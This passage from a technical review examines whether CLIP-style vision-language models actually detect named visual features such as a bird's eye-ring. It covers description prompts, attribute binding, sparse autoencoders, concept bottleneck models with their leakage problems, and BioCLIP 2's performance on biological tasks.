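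Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve the dispute in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*. Two of them were from the group behind the earlier negative result. They tested names and descriptions separately and together, using a larger version of CLIP. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for four of their nine datasets.

| Text for each category | Birds (CUB) | Flowers | Food | ImageNet |
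|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 63.1 | 77.4 | 91.8 | 71.6 |
| Name with its own descriptions | 63.5 | 78.9 | 92.4 | 75.0 |
| Name with shuffled descriptions | 62.1 | 78.7 | 91.6 | 70.1 |
| Descriptions only | 5.3 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 22.1 |

For birds, recognition depended mostly on the names. Replacing the right descriptions with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the names lowered it by 58.

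The accuracy in the last row is above the 0.5% that random guessing among 200 species would give, so the descriptions held some usable information. The result doesn't show that CLIP can't recognise the features, because the descriptions may have been too poor to identify a species, even for someone who could see every feature. Some of GPT-3's descriptions give traits that can't be seen, such as "a nocturnal bird", and many others fit dozens of species.

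Menon and Vondrick reported one result that names can't easily explain. They added photographs of two things that became famous after CLIP's training: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, and the word game Wordle. Searching by description put all the photographs of each among the top ten results. Searching by name found no Wordle pictures and only one of the ship, which had its name painted on the side. Descriptions can therefore help when the model hasn't learned a name. However, the test covered only two categories with a handful of pictures, and neither required telling near-identical things apart.

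### Replacing descriptions with random words

Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words or characters, in prompts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud". They averaged 30 such prompts for each category. Over eight datasets, the smallest version of CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.34% with names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. On CUB, the three figures were 51.28%, 52.47% and 52.38%.

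Adding nonsense to the prompts probably helps because each prompt gives a slightly different embedding of the same name, and the average is more reliable than any one of them. Real descriptions also vary the prompt, so they bring the same benefit whether or not CLIP can detect the features they describe. A small rise in accuracy after adding descriptions is therefore not evidence that a model recognises those features.

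Roth and colleagues also gave each category another category's full set of descriptions. Average accuracy across the eight datasets dropped from 58.56% to 55.03%, and accuracy on satellite images dropped by almost ten points, so the content of descriptions does affect CLIP's choices. But on CUB, CLIP identified birds about as accurately with another species' descriptions (52.52%) as with the correct ones (52.47%).

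In another test, they put a broad category before each name, as in "A photo of a bird: a vesper sparrow". This raised accuracy on CUB from 51.28% to 52.23%. Replacing "bird" with "land use", a phrase meant for the satellite images, gave 52.62%. The bird result is unusual, since the correct category worked best on most of the other datasets, but it is a reason not to read meaning into a gain of one point.

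The random-word control doesn't show that descriptions are useless. GPT-3's descriptions changed more of CLIP's answers than random words did, some for the better and some for the worse. Combining descriptions with random words and broad categories raised the eight-dataset average from 59.47% to 60.21%, although it made no difference on CUB. The control also doesn't show that CLIP is unable to detect an eye-ring, because a model could detect the ring perfectly and still gain little from it when every prompt includes the species name.

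### Choosing concepts without names

Zang and colleagues thought that Yun and colleagues' test had the opposite problem, because CLIP may miss a feature when it is described in a phrase written for a database of bird attributes, such as "crested head pattern", but recognise it in other words. They therefore looked for short phrases, which they call concepts, that work well with CLIP and contain no category names.

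They started with three million captioned web images and extracted the objects mentioned in the captions. For each object, GPT-3 proposed features that would help someone recognise it in a photo. Pooling these gave a list of general phrases, such as "yellow legs" and "white belly", that could apply to many objects. The team then ranked the phrases by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

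$$I(c)=\sum_{y}\sum_{x}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

In this formula, *x* is CLIP's similarity score between an image and the phrase *c*, and *y* is whether the language model labels the phrase as relevant to the object in the caption. A phrase ranks highly if CLIP's score tends to be high for images of objects that should have the feature and low for others. "Social birds" would rank low because being social is not a visible feature.

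With 400 phrases and a trained linear layer, the method correctly identified 83.4% of the birds in CUB. This is not a zero-shot result, and it has the same weakness as the 52.6% above, because a linear layer can use information unrelated to the meaning of the phrases. More relevant evidence comes from a test in which three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the phrases that contributed most to the answer described the image, for 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The table compares phrases selected by the full method with phrases the team picked at random from GPT-3's proposals.

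| Measure on CUB, in percent | GPT-3's phrases, picked at random | Phrases selected using CLIP as well |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 68.5 | 83.4 |
| Species named correctly after swapping in the "true" features | 3.6 | 44.6 |
| Top phrases that describe the image | 24.2 | 67.3 |
| Important visible features that the top phrases cover | 27.0 | 71.0 |

Zang and colleagues concluded that models like CLIP do learn visual concepts, and that earlier studies reached conflicting results because of how they chose and worded those concepts. The second row supports this, since it shows the result of the same swap that reduced Yun and colleagues' classifier to 8.0%. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Zang and colleagues used a larger CLIP and took the "true" features from a language model.

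The evidence supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. Because the method keeps only the phrases that CLIP handles well, it shows that CLIP can recognise some features, but these may not be the ones a birdwatcher needs. Even when a worker agrees that a gull has a white belly, CLIP may have scored that phrase highly because the whole picture looks like a gull. Ruling this out requires changing only the belly in the picture and checking whether the score drops.

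### What fine-tuning on descriptions changed

If the original CLIP makes little use of descriptions, further training might teach it to. Saha and colleagues tried this after their bird test found almost no benefit from adding descriptions to CLIP's prompts. They asked GPT-4 for the distinguishing features of each species, then fine-tuned CLIP on half of CUB's species, pairing each photograph with a randomly chosen description of its species. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other half.

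| Training text | Text used in the test | Accuracy on the other species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | Names | 50.54 |
| None (original CLIP) | Names and features | 50.71 |
| Names | Names | 50.81 |
| Names and features | Names | 52.29 |
| Names and features | Names and features | 53.34 |
| Names and habitats | Names and habitats | 53.69 |

Training on features added 2.8 points in all. Fine-tuning on names barely helped, so seeing more bird photographs can't explain the improvement. More than half of the gain remained when the test used only names, which suggests that the training improved the encoders generally rather than only teaching CLIP to use longer prompts.

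The last row makes the gain harder to interpret. Descriptions of a bird's habitat alone worked slightly better than descriptions of its appearance. Saha and colleagues suggest that habitat text describes the background of the photographs, so the model may have learned to use background such as grass instead of features such as the eye-ring. Combining features with habitats gave 54.01%, so the two kinds of text seem to provide partly different information.

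Two other results are better evidence about features. In one, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a large wildlife collection after removing every bird. Accuracy on the CUB test species still rose, from 52.83% to 53.89%, when the prompts combined features, habitats and taxonomy. Some of what the model learned from plants, fish and other organisms must have carried over to birds.

The other result avoids the name problem. Saha and colleagues ranked photographs of a single species by their similarity to one description, so the model couldn't use the species name to tell the photographs apart. For a description that mentioned an olive-green back, the fine-tuned model ranked birds with a visible olive-green tint first, while the original CLIP ranked birds with brown upperparts or hidden backs higher. This is the right kind of test for feature recognition, but they showed only a few examples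 and didn't report an overall score.

### Attribute binding

A male red-winged blackbird has a black body and red on its wings, and a male scarlet tanager has a red body and black wings. A model could detect red, black, a body and wings in photographs of both birds without detecting which part is which colour. Connecting a property to the thing that has it is called attribute binding. Without it, CLIP would give nearly the same score to a correct description of the blackbird and to one with the colours swapped.

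A failure to bind colours to body parts may explain part of what Yun and colleagues saw. If the score for "a photo of bird whose wing color is red" rises with red anywhere in the picture, it will be a poor guide to wing colour. They checked whether small body parts were the problem and found no strong link with size. The classifier's weights matched the true colour 56.4% of the time for the nape and 41.7% for the wings, although wings are much larger.

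The failure could lie in the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested each separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

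They then trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings alone to identify the colour of a given shape, and tested it on combinations it hadn't seen. It was right 96% of the time, and a classifier on the text embeddings was right every time. Random guessing among the eight colours would score 12%, but a fairer baseline is about 50%, which a classifier could reach by identifying the two colours in the scene and guessing which belonged to the shape. As a stricter check, the team trained encoders to recognise colours without connecting them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's embeddings did better on both, so they clearly contained more than a list of colours and shapes.

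If both embeddings contain the information, a simple adjustment should make it available to the match. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text embedding by a matrix *A* before comparing it with the image:

$$\text{score}=\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\,A\,f_{\text{text}}(c)\rangle$$

They trained only the matrix, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark built on everyday photographs, accuracy on captions with swapped words rose from 62% to 74%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from the image side, because the image classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% in crowded scenes. The shapes are also separate objects, while a bird's body and wings are parts of one animal. The experiments don't show whether CLIP's embeddings keep the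 colours of such parts separate.

Later work has looked for the cause. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) set out geometric conditions that a perfect version of CLIP would have to meet, including correct binding. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved that a version of these conditions can be met, even with embeddings of modest size. So nothing about comparing two embeddings makes binding impossible. Lo's explanation is that training hardly rewards it. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong captions that exchange the attributes of the right one, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the share that happen to contain the same words in another arrangement. For a loss that compares one right caption with one wrong caption, ignoring binding costs a model at most

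$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin by which the model rejects captions with different words, and *R* is how far scores vary among captions with the same words. The second term becomes tiny once the model can easily reject captions with different words. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the right words in the wrong arrangement, the first term is about 0.00007. A web caption about a black bird with red wings will almost never share a batch with one about a red bird with black wings. Look-alike species pose the same problem in a milder form.

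Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 models. The difference between an image's scores for two captions can't exceed the distance between the captions' embeddings. Swapping the colours of two objects in a caption moved its embedding only 25% to 35% as far as Lo's theory allows, given how similar the embeddings of reworded captions need to be. The model that came closest to this limit had been fine-tuned on captions with swapped words. These measurements fit with the perfect accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' text classifier. The two captions' embeddings differ, but too little to change CLIP's ordinary score much, and a trained matrix can enlarge the difference.

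*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examined whether binding information is missing from the image encoder or is lost when the encoder condenses its patch embeddings into one. It recovered binding information from local regions of unmodified encoders. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that the similarity between captions often doesn't match the similarity between their images. In one example, two captions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 while their images had a similarity of −0.06. Overall, similarities differed about three times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two text models. Most of this evidence points to the single embeddings and the comparison between them as the source of the failures, and suggests that the image encoder often captures more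 information than the matching score uses.

### Generative models

A generative model can avoid some of these problems because it usually receives the separate patch embeddings. But it can still rely on the name, by recognising the species and then reporting the eye-ring from memory.

In 2024, Jeonghwan Kim and Heng Ji introduced Finer, a benchmark for fine-grained recognition by generative models. They found that models of the time, such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, described whole images well but did poorly at naming exact categories and listing their detailed attributes. The models could often use knowledge about a category when it was mentioned in text but not when it was shown in a picture. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful for showing that knowing about a feature and recognising it in an image are separate abilities.

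*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies binding errors in generative models, where a model gives one object a property that belongs to another of the same kind in the picture. In a photograph of a mixed flock, for example, it might report an eye-ring on the wrong sparrow. A check for invented details wouldn't catch this error, because the feature is in the photograph.

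Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent models from answering from memory. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, has 2,876 short questions that ordinary people can answer by looking and where background knowledge doesn't help. Current models showed consistent weaknesses on it. *Humanity's First Exam*, a broader test that Google researchers published the same month (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, so the model must bind each colour to the right letter as well as recognise it.

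The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, probably because reasoning can't restore a detail that the encoder lost.

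The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends partly on the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it over-represents what those models found hard. None of the questions needs specialist knowledge, so the scores don't measure how accurately models recognise eye-rings or wing bars.

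## Can the features inside a model be found, named and checked?

Changing the words in a prompt shows how a model's answers change, but reveals little about how the model computes them. To learn more, researchers can search a trained model for parts that correspond to visible features, or build a classifier that must score named features, such as "white eye-ring", before naming a bird.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

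An encoder contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that responded to the same idea in different forms. One responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". According to Fortune (2021), another responded to the colour yellow, the word "yellow", and the words "banana" and "lemon".

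Goh told Fortune that such networks might be easier to understand than people think. But a neuron that responds to the word "banana" is a poor detector of yellow feathers, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each feature involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

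### Sparse autoencoders

A feature that involves many neurons may still correspond to a single direction in the embedding, meaning a fixed combination of its numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called components, and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on CLIP's patch embeddings. It first calculates how active each component is, then rebuilds the embedding:

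$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of one patch, *f(x)* lists the components' activities, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt embedding. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which switches those components off. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one component's direction, and the *b* terms are learned offsets. Training lowers the loss

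$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder had 24,576 components for embeddings of 768 numbers, so without the second term it could have rebuilt each embedding in countless ways.

The penalty favours components that match recurring patterns. Suppose blue feathers add 3 units in one direction to a patch's embedding. A component pointing in that direction can rebuild this part with an activity of 3, for a penalty of $3\lambda$. Two components, one 45 degrees to each side, could also rebuild it, but each would need an activity of 2.12, for a total penalty of $4.24\lambda$. If blue feathers are common in the training images, a component dedicated to them lowers the loss. However, the formula doesn't include human concepts,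 so a component may match a pattern that nobody has a word for.

People usually name a component by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the CUB photographs that most activated one component showed birds with white throats and black eyes. That label is plausible, but the birds may share other features. Stevens and colleagues report a label that failed. A component in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

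Another method starts with the words. SpLiCE, introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a combination of a few word embeddings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_{c}\ \lVert a-Dc\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

where *a* is the image embedding, each column of *D* is the text embedding of a word or phrase, and *c* lists how much of each to use. Every component has a name from the start, and nobody needs to retrain CLIP. But the method can only find what the vocabulary covers and what CLIP's text embeddings point to correctly. It might describe a vesper sparrow as "sparrow", "brown" and "grassland" even if the image embedding also contains information about the eye-ring.

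### Changing a component and changing a picture

Stevens and colleagues tested one label by experiment. They gave CLIP a photograph of a blue jay, which a classifier using CLIP's embeddings identified correctly. They then selected the patches showing the wing and found a component that also responded to blue feathers in other photographs. When they reduced that component's activity, rebuilt the embeddings and ran the classifier again, it identified the bird as a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

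A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, and those errors could have changed the answer by themselves. To prevent this, the team added the original error back:

$$x'=\hat{x}'+(x-\hat{x})=x+W_{\text{dec}}\left(f'-f\right)$$

Here *f′* is the edited list of activities, and $\hat{x}'$ is the embedding rebuilt from it. The new embedding *x′* differs from the original only along the direction of the edited component, so the edit must have caused the change.

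This experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible label because a component can be active for every blue jay without affecting the answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about components whose top images look alike. The experiment doesn't fully confirm the label, though, because suppressing a component for blue jays in general might also have moved the answer to the next most similar bird. Testing the same component on other blue birds would help distinguish the two explanations. Stevens and colleagues found their examples by manual exploration and did not measure how often such edits work.

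An experiment can also run in the other direction, by changing the picture and observing the component. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image generator to edit one feature of a bird photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird's pose and background. Before the test, they matched each of CUB's attributes to the components, up to three, that best predicted it. They then calculated

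$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the components for the added feature, counting each group as 1 if any of its components is active and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed feature. Suppose the "spotted breast" components switch on in 40% of the edited photographs and the "plain breast" components switch off in 30%, with no changes the other way. The score is then 0.4 − (−0.3), or 0.7, out of a maximum of 2.

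Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, as they should. Trained ones did better, but their components matched CUB's attributes much less well than simple classifiers trained with labels on the same embeddings did. The embeddings therefore contained information about features that the autoencoders didn't isolate. Adding components didn't reliably help. In one common type of autoencoder, larger versions matched the attributes better statistically but responded less reliably to the edits.

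Checks that take less effort can be misleading. Klotz and colleagues found that a popular score, based on how similar a component's top images are, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from random numbers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how well a language model can predict a component's activity. The language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what the component detects, and uses that guess to predict the component's activity on other images. The researchers checked this score in a user study. They also found that it didn't correlate with the standard measures, which didn't correlate with one another either.

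Some of the best natural-history results come from a model trained without text. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the image encoder DINOv3 on 24,800 photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies, a group in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. They ranked components by how well they separated two look-alike subspecies:

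$$\text{selectivity}=2\left|\frac{U}{n_1n_2}-0.5\right|$$

The fraction is the probability that a random photograph of one subspecies activates the component more than a random photograph of the other. If that happens 95% of the time, the selectivity is 0.9. An expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked components for each of three pairs of subspecies. In each pair, three to five of the components, including the top one, matched a known distinguishing trait, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing. One of the top photographs showed a mislabelled butterfly.

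The same team compared DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text. On a collection of labelled scenes, autoencoders found a reasonably good component for 57.6% of categories with DINOv3 but only 9.2% with Perception Encoder. The models differ in more than their use of text, so text may not explain the gap. Still, the result shows that a model can represent features that identify a category without having learned words for them.

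### Deciding through named features

A concept bottleneck model includes the names in its design. The model consists of two functions:

$$\hat{c}=g(x),\qquad \hat{y}=h(\hat{c})$$

The function *g* turns an image *x* into scores for named features, and *h* chooses a category from those scores alone. Lampert and colleagues' attribute method had the same two stages, but it took the link between features and categories from a table, whereas *h* learns that link from examples.

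Suppose *g* scores three features in a photograph of a vesper sparrow. It gives 0.9 for a streaked breast and 0.1 for a yellowish stripe over the eye. The eye-ring also gets only 0.1 because a shadow hides part of it. For each species, *h* multiplies the scores by the weights below and adds the results to get a total.

| Species | Weight of eye-ring | Weight of streaks | Weight of yellowish stripe | Total with eye-ring at 0.1 | Total with eye-ring at 1 |
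|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper sparrow | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Song sparrow | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Savannah sparrow | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

The model predicts "song sparrow" with a probability of about 40%. A birdwatcher who can see the ring changes the ring's score to 1, and the prediction becomes "vesper sparrow" with a probability of 99%. She didn't need to know the species to make this one correction.

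*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train *g* and *h*: separately, one after the other, or together. With separate training, *h* learns from the true features. With the other two methods, *h* learns from the scores that *g* produces, including *g*'s mistakes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported that the training method and the architecture both affect how well corrections work.

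*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains how correcting a concept score can lead to a wrong prediction. If the eye-ring score was high in training whenever a bird looked like a vesper sparrow, *h* will have learned to treat a high score as evidence of that species. Someone who sees an eye ring on a different bird and raises the score may then push the model towards the wrong answer.

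### Features proposed by a language model

Many newer versions avoid labelling features by hand by using a language model to propose them and CLIP to score them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, obtained the features from GPT-3, as Menon and Vondrick had, and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for them. Without labelled eye-rings, nothing in training checks whether the eye-ring score matches actual eye-rings.

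An earlier system of this kind used 50 features per category, or 10,000 for CUB's 200 species. Yan and colleagues found that with 512 features, random words did as well as features from GPT-3. They attribute this to random text embeddings being nearly at right angles to one another. The CLIP version they used has embeddings of 512 numbers, so scores for 512 random phrases preserve almost everything in the image embedding, whatever the phrases mean. With only 64 phrases, random words did much worse.

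They then looked for a short list that would still work. Their program learns a small number of directions that separate the species, keeps them close to CLIP's text embeddings, and replaces each with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's list. With 32 phrases, the classifier correctly identified 60.3% of CUB's birds, compared with 65.2% for 312 phrases. When CLIP scored 32 of CUB's own attributes instead, accuracy was 28.7%.

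A person can read all 32 phrases, which makes the classifier much easier to inspect. But as with Yun and colleagues' classifier, its accuracy doesn't show that CLIP detects the features the phrases describe.

A fixed list causes difficulties when someone adds a species, because it may lack the features needed to describe it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, organised descriptions by general attributes that all categories share, such as colour and shape. For CUB, they used 37 attributes, and a language model described every species on each one. The program compares a photograph with each species' own descriptions:

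$$\text{score}(j)=\sum_{a}w_{j,a}\,s_{j,a}$$

Here $s_{j,a}$ measures how well the photograph matches the description of attribute *a* for species *j*, and $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of that attribute for that species. To add a species, a user needs descriptions for the same 37 attributes. The weights come from the species already in the model:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_i \frac{\exp(n_i\cdot n_{\text{new}})}{\sum_l \exp(n_l\cdot n_{\text{new}})}\,w_i$$

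where each *n* is the text embedding of a species name. If the vesper sparrow is new, other sparrows influence its weights more than gulls do. This works well if the same attributes matter for all sparrows, but may underrate the eye-ring if the other sparrows don't have one.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to stop classifiers from relying on an object's surroundings, for example by recognising a tiger from the jungle around it. Their design keeps "jungle" out of the tiger's descriptions, but the jungle in the picture may still affect the score for "orange with black stripes".

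The list of features can also come from a sparse autoencoder. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names an autoencoder's components and trains a classifier on them. In a test with landbirds and waterbirds, it kept only five components for each class, few enough for a person to sort by whether they relate to the bird or to something else.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a feature's score contains information about something other than the named feature. For example, a model might give eye-ring scores of 0.91 to vesper sparrows and 0.84 to another species with a ring. Both scores mean that a ring is present, but *h* can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that, when deciding whether someone was male, encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

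*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure that compares what a score reveals about the category with what the true feature reveals. A version for one feature is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score for feature *i*, $c_i$ is the true value, and *y* is the category. *I* is mutual information, and *H(y)* is the uncertainty about the category before seeing any features. A value of zero means that the score reveals no more about the category than the true feature does.

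A low leakage value can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a type called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's feature scores didn't leak information about the category because the model predicts the category from the image instead of from those scores.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, retraining a model after giving each image another image's feature labels. The labels then carry no information about the image, so a model that depends on the features' meanings should do no better than guessing. A version with features from a language model leaked strongly in this test, because its second stage could predict the category from small differences in the scores.

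Rounding each score to yes or no removes those differences, but may not stop leakage on CUB. Most concept bottleneck models for CUB train on 112 attributes with species-wide labels like those Yun and colleagues used. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a model can learn to recognise the species and then reproduce its list of features, which makes it appear to identify them almost perfectly. Leakage can make a model more accurate when its list of features is incomplete, but it makes the scores less useful as explanations.

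### Do the scores match the named features?

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of birds with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that detects features should report the yellow crown. One concept bottleneck model instead listed exactly the features of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

People reported the new feature 94.0% of the time. The best bottleneck model reported it 45.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers, but a model that usually answers "no" would also score low. Comparing how often a model reports the new feature and the one it replaced avoids this problem. A standard model with separately trained functions reported the new feature in 40.8% of cases and the missing original in 48.4%, so its answers seem to depend more on the species than on the visible feature.

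CLIP did better. Bader and colleagues tested it by having it choose among the options for one body part, such as different crown colours. The larger of two versions chose the new feature 45.5% of the time and the original 26.8%, while random guessing would choose each 9.3% of the time. These pictures separate the feature from the species, so this is good evidence that CLIP detects some features. However, the species still influences its answer, and people did much better, choosing correctly 92.4% of the time. The pictures are synthetic, but human checkers judged nearly all the labels correct.

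Saralajew and colleagues checked which parts of a photograph determine the scores. They built a model that calculates each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which patch produced it. When the model learned from species-wide labels, the deciding patch was near the correct part for 80% of head features but only 18% of body features. The head alone is often enough to identify a species, and the model used it to predict wing, body and tail features as well. Training on labels for individual photographs gave 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but still only 8% for tails.

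They also blurred the relevant body part in photographs given to a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each feature with a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring changed the model's species answer in 19.4% of cases but lowered the feature's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person reading the scores would have had little indication of why the answer changed.

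### What the bottleneck costs

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept bottleneck models with an ordinary classifier that used the same type of image encoder. Three of the models pass graded scores to the second stage, and three pass yes-or-no values. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Graded scores | Yes-or-no values |
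|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| Objects and animals with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |
| Everyday objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |

PartImageNet has only 40 features for 158 categories, and a classifier given the true features is right about 12% of the time. Models with graded scores reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from leakage, which is information that the named features don't contain. Models with yes-or-no scores lost that information and did about as well as the features allow.

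On CUB, the bottleneck seems to lose almost no accuracy, even with yes-or-no values, probably because the species-wide labels nearly identify the species by themselves. Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the features that people had marked in each photograph, and the best was right 37.5% of the time using the standard 112 attributes. Yan and colleagues reached 47.4% with all 312. Both figures may be too low, since the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label can't record how long a bill is.

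Limiting how much of the photograph the model can use gives another estimate of the loss in accuracy. A classifier using only the feature scores identified 72% of the birds when each score could draw on the whole photograph, and 43% when each could draw only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Some of that drop reflects features that don't fit into a small patch, such as the shape of a wing, and changing the encoder may also have affected accuracy.

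## Does a model trained to name species work for other biological tasks?

Training on species names doesn't directly reward a model for detecting differences within a species, such as age or illness. But BioCLIP 2, the 2025 successor to BioCLIP, outperformed general models on several tasks that its training labels don't cover. Some of those tasks are easier for a model that recognises the species, so the results need to be interpreted task by task.

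### What BioCLIP 2 learned from

Gu and colleagues trained BioCLIP 2 on TreeOfLife-200M, a collection of 214 million images covering about 952,000 taxa. Most of the images came through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records from museums and wildlife apps. It supplied 151 million photographs by members of the public, 51.8 million images of museum specimens and about 618,000 from camera traps. The average is 225 images per taxon, but birds and flowering plants have millions of images, while some groups of microscopic organisms have a dozen or fewer.

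Like BioCLIP, the model learns to match each image to its common name, scientific name or taxonomic sequence. It started from a version of CLIP with a larger image encoder than BioCLIP's. To preserve what CLIP had already learned, the training data also included 26 million ordinary web images with their captions. These image-caption pairs had their own projector, as captions do in BioCAP.

Over ten zero-shot naming tasks, BioCLIP 2 averaged 55.6%, compared with 37.6% for BioCLIP and 25.5% for the CLIP model it started from. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 83.8% on fungi but fell from 6.1% to 3.9% on plankton. These tasks use short lists of candidate names, with only 25 in the fungi test. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 with roughly a million candidate names. The model picked the right species 54.5% of the time and a species from the right phylum 92.5%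 of the time.

Tests by other groups can overstate the model's ability if its training data included the test photographs. In *ShellfishNet* (2026), a test on molluscs, BioCLIP 2 scored 88.0% zero-shot, while the best of 23 models fine-tuned for the task scored 84.4%. But most of the test photographs came from iNaturalist, a wildlife app that also supplied 135 million of BioCLIP 2's training images, and nobody could check for overlap. Gu and colleagues removed copies of their own test images from the training data, but this doesn't prevent overlap with tests that other people build later.

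### Five tests beyond naming

A high score on a general image benchmark doesn't show that a model will work well for biology. *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 models and found that higher ImageNet accuracy no longer predicted better results on three ecology tasks among models above about 75%.

Gu and colleagues therefore ran five frozen-feature tests. One comparison model was DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without text. During training, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, and one copy learns to predict the other's output. The scores below are percentages, but each test uses its own measure.

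| Test | CLIP | DINOv2 | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish habitat and ecological role (FishNet) | 27.9 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| Natural-world attributes (NeWT) | 83.4 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Animal traits (AwA2) | 61.6 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| Herbarium specimens (Herbarium 19) | 18.2 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 48.6 |
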